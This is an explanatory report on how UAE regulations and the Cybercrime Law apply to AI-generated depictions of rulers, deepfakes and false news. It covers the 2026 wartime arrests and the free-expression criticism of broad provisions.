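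By November 2026 the Authority was using AI to monitor social media. *How AI helped the UAE fight fake news during recent attacks* (Ali, 2026) reports a speech by its secretary-general, Mohammed Saeed Al Shehhi, who held the same post at the Council when it signed the Presight contract. Al Shehhi said the authorities had used AI to find misleading posts about the country before, during and after the attacks, but that people remained responsible for verification and decisions. The Authority was still developing a unified monitoring platform with early warnings of disinformation campaigns. Ali does not name Presight or mention unapproved depictions.

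The Authority can therefore search content at scale, at least for disinformation. When the Penalties Resolution came out, Badr wrote that it was unclear whether the violations committee would monitor content itself or only respond to complaints from the public. The speech did not settle this, because Al Shehhi did not say whether the monitoring teams pass cases to the committee.

### The warning of September 2026

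The Authority's warning of 29 September 2026 is shorter and milder than the Council's 2025 statement. The Council called unapproved depiction an explicit "legal violation", while the Authority, in the Arabic text that Emarat Al Youm published, called it a violation of media content standards. The Authority also left out the Council's paragraph on hate speech and defamation, which included the reference to fines.

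The milder wording probably does not reduce anyone's legal risk, because the Penalties Resolution remains in force whether or not a social media post mentions it. The Authority may just have wanted a text short enough for X and for Instagram, where Al Bayan found the same warning. But dropping the word "legal" makes the claim easier to defend.

When the Authority repeated its warning, it mentioned no incident and gave no figures for complaints or violations. It may have repeated the warning because people had ignored the first one. This is plausible, since image generators became better and more widely available over the year.

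The reminder may also have been a routine part of the public campaign on media standards that the Authority had been running. Al Kaabi linked the campaign to the rapid evolution of media and to the fact that "anyone can become a content creator or influencer", according to Communicate Online's *UAE expands media standards campaign amid AI content growth*. A reminder almost exactly a year after the first would fit such a campaign, especially from a new body that had not yet issued the rule under its own name.

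The repeat shows that the regulator still considered the rule to be in force and thought some people didn't know about it or needed reminding. Readers can't tell from it whether unapproved depictions had become more or less common, and neither the Council nor the Authority has published a count of them or of the approvals it has granted.

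## How does the rule fit with the UAE's other rules on deepfakes?

As of early December 2026, the UAE appears to have no law specifically about deepfakes, meaning realistic images, videos or audio recordings made or altered with AI. Prosecutors rely mainly on Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021 ("the Cybercrime Law"), which carries prison terms. Most of its relevant offences require something that the 2025 statement does not, such as false information or intent to insult. But Article 19 makes it a crime to post content that breaches the media content standards. If a court accepted the Council's reading of those standards, someone who posted a harmless AI portrait without approval could go to prison for up to a year.

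### What the Cybercrime Law covers

The official English text, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021), does not mention AI. Its definition of data includes images, videos and sounds of any origin, so the general offences also apply to deepfakes. These are the most relevant:

| Article | Conduct | Prison term | Fine in dirhams |
|---|---|---|---|
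| 19 | Managing an account that posts content in breach of media content standards | Up to 1 year | 30,000 to 300,000 |
| 25 | Publishing material in order to mock the state, its founding leaders, its flag or its national public figures, or to damage their dignity | Up to 5 years | Up to 500,000 |
| 40 | Obtaining money or another benefit through online fraud or impersonation | At least 1 year | 250,000 to 1 million |
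| 43 | Insulting someone online or exposing them to contempt | Not specified | 250,000 to 500,000 |
| 44 | Altering a recording, photo or scene in order to defame or insult someone | At least 1 year | 250,000 to 500,000 |
| 52 | Spreading false news or rumours | At least 1 year, or 2 years in a crisis | At least 100,000, or 200,000 in a crisis |
| 54 | Creating or modifying a bot to spread false news | Up to 2 years | 100,000 to 1 million |

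Articles 25 and 52 prescribe both prison and a fine. Under the others, a court can impose either or both.

These articles appear to be unchanged since 2021. Mondaq's *Combating rumors and cybercrimes* describes a 2024 amendment, but it concerned Article 21, on terrorist groups. A December 2025 decree amended the general Crimes and Penalties Law instead, according to Aletihad's *UAE Government issues Federal Decree-Law amending certain provisions* (2025).

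Article 44 comes closest to describing a deepfake. Its last paragraph applies to anyone who uses technology to "modify or process any record, photo or scene" in order to defame or insult another person. A video that puts a minister's face on someone else's body fits easily. A picture generated from a written prompt fits less well, because there may be no original to modify, although a prosecutor could argue that the software processed a "scene". Article 43 covers insults however the offender made them, and treats insulting a public official over their work as more serious.

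Article 25 is the criminal provision closest to the 2025 statement. Its list of protected subjects ends with "any of its national public figures" in one English version and "any national symbols" in the Chambers guide. Both phrases may translate the Arabic *rumuz*, which the Council also used in 2025 and which can mean emblems or people of symbolic standing. On that reading, the Council's "national symbols" would include people as well as flags.

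To convict under Article 25, a court must find an intention to mock or to damage reputation, prestige or dignity. The article therefore covers a satirical AI video but not a friendly picture with a ruler. A visible "made with AI" label on the video would be no defence, because the offence does not require deception.

Article 52, on false news, is the broadest. It covers people who forward material as well as those who make it, and it applies to misleading reports and to reports "contrary to what has been announced officially". It also mentions inciting public opinion, disturbing the peace and harming the public interest or the economy, but the grammar doesn't make clear whether all false news must have those effects to be covered, or only "provocative advertisements". Penalties are higher if the material stirs up public opinion against the authorities or the offender acts during an epidemic,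 crisis, emergency or disaster.

Article 54 makes it an offence to create or modify an "e-robot" with the intention of spreading false news. The law defines an e-robot as a program that runs automated tasks, which could describe an image generator. The offence covers building a network of accounts that automatically posts fake speeches, but probably not typing a prompt into a commercial image generator, because that doesn't create or modify the program.

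Deepfakes can also fall under offences that have little to do with politics. Someone who clones a relative's voice to obtain a bank transfer commits fraud under Article 40. Article 48 covers misleading advertisements, such as a fake celebrity endorsement, and Article 34 covers obscene material. The law's definition of child pornography includes fictional and simulated scenes, so it extends to AI images.

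The Cybercrime Law also applies to more people than the Media Law. Under Article 69, it covers acts committed abroad that affect the UAE's interests or harm its nationals or residents, as well as offenders whom the authorities later find in the country. A user in Karachi who posts a mocking video of a ruler may not be subject to the media content standards but could still be arrested on a later trip to Dubai.

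### How the offences differ from the 2025 statement

| | The 2025 statement | The main criminal offences |
|---|---|---|
| What must the authorities prove? | That someone used AI to depict a symbol or public figure without official approval | Intent to mock (Article 25), intent to defame or insult (Article 44), or the spreading of false news (Article 52) |
| Is harm or falsity necessary? | Neither | Article 52 requires false or misleading content, or a conflict with an official announcement. Articles 25 and 44 require hostile intent but not actual harm |
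| Who decides? | The regulator's violations committee | Prosecutors and the courts |
| What is the penalty? | Fines and loss of permits | Prison, fines, confiscation of devices and bans on internet use |

Article 19 partly removes these differences. It applies to everyone who manages a website or account that posts content "that does not comply with the media content standards", and the law's definition of a website includes personal pages on social media. Article 19 doesn't require falsity, harm or an intention to offend. It may also avoid the question of whether an ordinary user "practises" media, because managing an account is enough.

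A prosecutor who used Article 19 against an unapproved but respectful portrait would first have to persuade a court that the standards include an approval requirement. The defendant could reply that the published standards contain no such requirement, and that the article refers to standards "issued by the authorities concerned", not to a regulator's later explanation of them in the press. That seems a good defence, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

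Although the maximum term is short, Article 71 classifies breaches of Articles 19, 25 and 52 as crimes against state security. For crimes in that category, Article 62 lets the authorities order someone to correct or remove content, or have others disable or block access to it. Refusing such an order carries a fine of AED 300,000 to AED 1 million under Article 53.

Under Article 67, the prosecution or the court can accept a settlement payment from a person accused of any of these three offences, which ends the case. For a breach of Article 19, the payment is between AED 15,000 and AED 150,000 before the case goes to court, and between AED 60,000 and AED 200,000 afterwards.

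One post can lead to both a regulator's fine and a prosecution. The Media Law leaves room for criminal punishment after an administrative penalty, though the Cybercrime Law does not explicitly provide for both, and its Article 72 only preserves heavier penalties under other laws. Suppose someone posts a fake video during a national emergency in which a minister announces that banks will close. The violations committee could fine the person at least AED 10,000 for publishing false news. A prosecutor could also charge the person under Article 52 of the Cybercrime Law, where the minimum penalty would be two years in prison and a fine of AED 200,000. If the person also wanted to ridicule the minister, Article 25 would apply too.

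The picture of the influencer drinking coffee with a ruler carries much less criminal risk. Articles 25, 43 and 44 don't apply because it doesn't mock or insult anyone. A prosecutor could argue that the picture is false data under Article 52 if it is realistic, unlabelled and shows a meeting that never happened, although that would be a severe response to a boast. Article 19 would still be relevant, as would the difficulty about approval.

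### The arrests during the Iranian attacks

The largest known use of the criminal rules against AI content came in March 2026, after Iran fired missiles and drones at the UAE in response to American and Israeli strikes. Attorney-General Hamad Saif Al Shamsi ordered the arrest of 35 people over social media posts and sent them for expedited trial. Many of the defendants had allegedly posted real footage or praised Iran, although reports of the arrests often emphasise AI.

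Al Shamsi announced the first ten arrests on 14 March. According to Aletihad's *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial* (2026), which carried the state news agency's text, the ten had published real footage of air defences in operation and AI clips of explosions, fires and strikes on landmarks. It is unclear from the announcement which defendants had posted which material.

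The announcement of 25 more arrests the next day was clearer. It divided the defendants into three groups, as Aletihad's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026) reported, and Gulf News' *Major offences that could get one year jail and Dh100,000 fine* listed the people in each:

- Twelve had published real footage of missiles, interceptions or damage, some with added commentary and sound effects.
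- Seven had published AI fabrications, or footage from other countries that they presented as coming from the UAE.
- Six had praised "a hostile state" and its leaders.

So at most 17 of the 35 were accused of fabricating content with AI, counting the seven and all of the first ten. The true number is probably lower, because some of the seven may only have relabelled old foreign footage. None of the published accusations concerned an unapproved depiction of an Emirati leader or national symbol, though some clips showed national flags to make false scenes more convincing.

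The Attorney-General said the offences carried at least a year in prison and a fine of at least AED 100,000, which matches the ordinary penalty in Article 52. He cited no special penalty for AI clips, which supports the view that the UAE has no separate deepfake offence. His choice of the lower penalty is odd because Article 52 doubles both minimums in a crisis. DW's *Iran strikes highlight Dubai influencers' free speech limits* (2026) reports an earlier warning from prosecutors that combined the higher fine of AED 200,000 with the lower prison term of one year.

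Al Shamsi also said that publishing such clips could harm public security "whether real or fabricated". Prosecutors did not treat authenticity as a defence. They could argue, without having to show that AI was used, that misleading commentary brings real footage under Article 52, or that footage of air defences endangers national security, which is an offence under Article 23.

The 35 were part of a much larger campaign. Abu Dhabi Police announced 109 arrests for filming sites and circulating incorrect information, according to CP24's *Abu Dhabi police arrest over 100 for filming posting misleading info* (2026). In June, Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026) reported at least 375 announced arrests and detentions in the UAE between 3 March and 8 April. A Gulf News headline attributes 375 arrests to Abu Dhabi Police alone, so it is unclear whether the 375 include the Attorney-General's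 35.

Apparently no verdict against any of the 35 has been publicly reported. The campaign group Detained in Dubai announced the release of two other detainees, a flight attendant and a 60-year-old Londoner, in April in *British Cybercrime Prisoners Freed from Dubai After Intensive Diplomatic Pressure*. Estimates of how many Britons were detained vary widely. Coast FM's *As many as 70 Brits detained in UAE over Iran war images* gives both the campaigners' figure and the British Foreign Office's reference to a "small number".

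A case about chicken prices gives a better idea of how a false news prosecution can end. *«الاتحادية الاستئنافية» تدين 7 متهمين.. وتُغرّمهم 3.5 ملايين درهم* (عابد, 2026), published in Emarat Al Youm, reports that in September 2026 a federal appeal court in Abu Dhabi fined seven people AED 500,000 each for spreading false information that contradicted official data, fixing prices and misleading customers. The court also confiscated their phones, ordered the deletion of online groups and closed an account. The report mentions no prison sentence. The case did not involve AI, and because the convictions involved three laws, it is impossible to tell how much of the fine was for false news.

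### The vehicle rule and the AI charter

The Interior Ministry's guidelines on car decorations for the 2026 national day are much more explicit than the 2025 statement. They ban AI images of Sheikh Zayed, with no exception for images that an official has approved. *What motorists can and cannot do when displaying Sheikh Zayed's images* (Ata, 2026) lists other conditions, including a dignified position on the car and no combination with designs unsuited to his stature, but mentions no penalty.

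Motorists can follow this rule without applying for approval, because they only need to put an unaltered photograph in a suitable place. A well-meaning print shop could still break it by using AI to sharpen an old photograph for a large sticker, even though the ministry asks for clear images. The guidelines cover only one man's image on vehicles during a holiday, so they do not supply the missing general rule on AI depictions.

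The UAE's 2024 Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence is broader than the 2025 rule but not binding. It sets out principles such as safety, privacy, transparency and human oversight. It creates no offence or approval procedure, so a regulator could cite it to explain a policy but not to fine someone.

### Public order and free expression

The government's case for strict rules starts from the harm that convincing fakes can do. The UAE Government's official portal says the aims of the Cybercrime Law include fighting rumours and fake news, protecting people from electronic fraud, and defending privacy and personal rights. The Iran war made the first aim more urgent. *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports that Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, warned that misinformation combined with AI could become a weapon.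 A fake video of a missile hitting a hotel could cause a panic or send ambulances to the wrong place, and an official denial might come too late to prevent it.

Fraud is a more everyday concern. Abigael (2026), in *Dubai cyber chief urges public to be vigilant over AI-powered deepfake threat*, reported advice for families and friends to agree on "safe words" to guard against scams. A fake video of a trusted leader recommending an investment could do similar damage on a larger scale. Dignity is another argument for the rule, since public figures have an interest in not being shown in degrading scenes, even when every viewer knows the scenes are fake.

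Amnesty International agrees that states may counter misinformation and protect national security, and may limit some rights during armed conflict. But it says restrictions must be clearly and precisely set out in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be strictly necessary and proportionate. It believes the Gulf states' "vaguely worded and overly broad" provisions do not meet these requirements. It says international law generally protects people who film the area of an air strike or share reports and opinions about a conflict.

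The wording of the Cybercrime Law supports the complaint that it is too broad. A journalist who correctly reports that an official casualty figure is too low has published something "contrary to what has been announced officially". The law's definition of illegal content also includes material that would reduce public confidence in a government body, which accurate reporting of a scandal can easily do. A prosecutor might not bring charges over such a report, but the journalist has to decide whether to publish before knowing that.

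Two episodes in 2026 suggest how the pressure reaches publishers. According to Amnesty International, the UAE asked Meta in March to restrict 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts for reporting on regional conflicts and security. Meta found no breach of its own standards but restricted them. In July prosecutors investigated a news agency, apparently Reuters, over an incorrect report of explosions in central Dubai. Gulf News' *UAE Public Prosecution widens probe into false Dubai explosion report* (2026) says prosecutors summoned those responsible for preparing, approving and publishing the report, and continued the investigation after the agency had withdrawn it and apologised. An agency that risks a criminal investigation for an honest mistake has a reason to hold back reports that are true but hard to confirm, though the government can fairly reply that false news of explosions is dangerous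 in wartime.

Influencers were similarly unsure. DW quoted one in Dubai who said during the first attacks, "I don't know what I'm allowed to say". Others posted short videos with pictures of Dubai's ruler and crown prince, saying they were not scared because they knew who protected them. DW does not describe the pictures as AI-generated, but the Council's rule is not limited to AI. DW reported no action against these posts and did not say whether anyone had approved them. If officials tolerate unapproved praise but punish unapproved criticism, the approval requirement in practice regulates opinion, but there has been too little enforcement to know whether officials do this.

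Amnesty International did not discuss the 2025 statement, and it is unclear whether any other rights or press-freedom organisation has. Its test of legitimate aim and strict necessity can still be applied here. Preventing deception and insult is a legitimate aim, but the Cybercrime Law already punishes deepfakes that deceive, defraud, defame or mock. The approval requirement mainly extends the restrictions to depictions that do none of these things, such as tributes and clearly labelled illustrations, so it is hard to defend as strictly necessary.

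The rule's defenders could answer that intent is hard to prove and courts are slow. A regulator that only has to show that an image wasn't approved can act faster, and a fine is milder than prison. But a duty to label AI images would also be quick to enforce, and it would restrict less speech. Labels would not satisfy a leader who objects to a degrading video that nobody mistakes for real, but Article 25 already covers that case.
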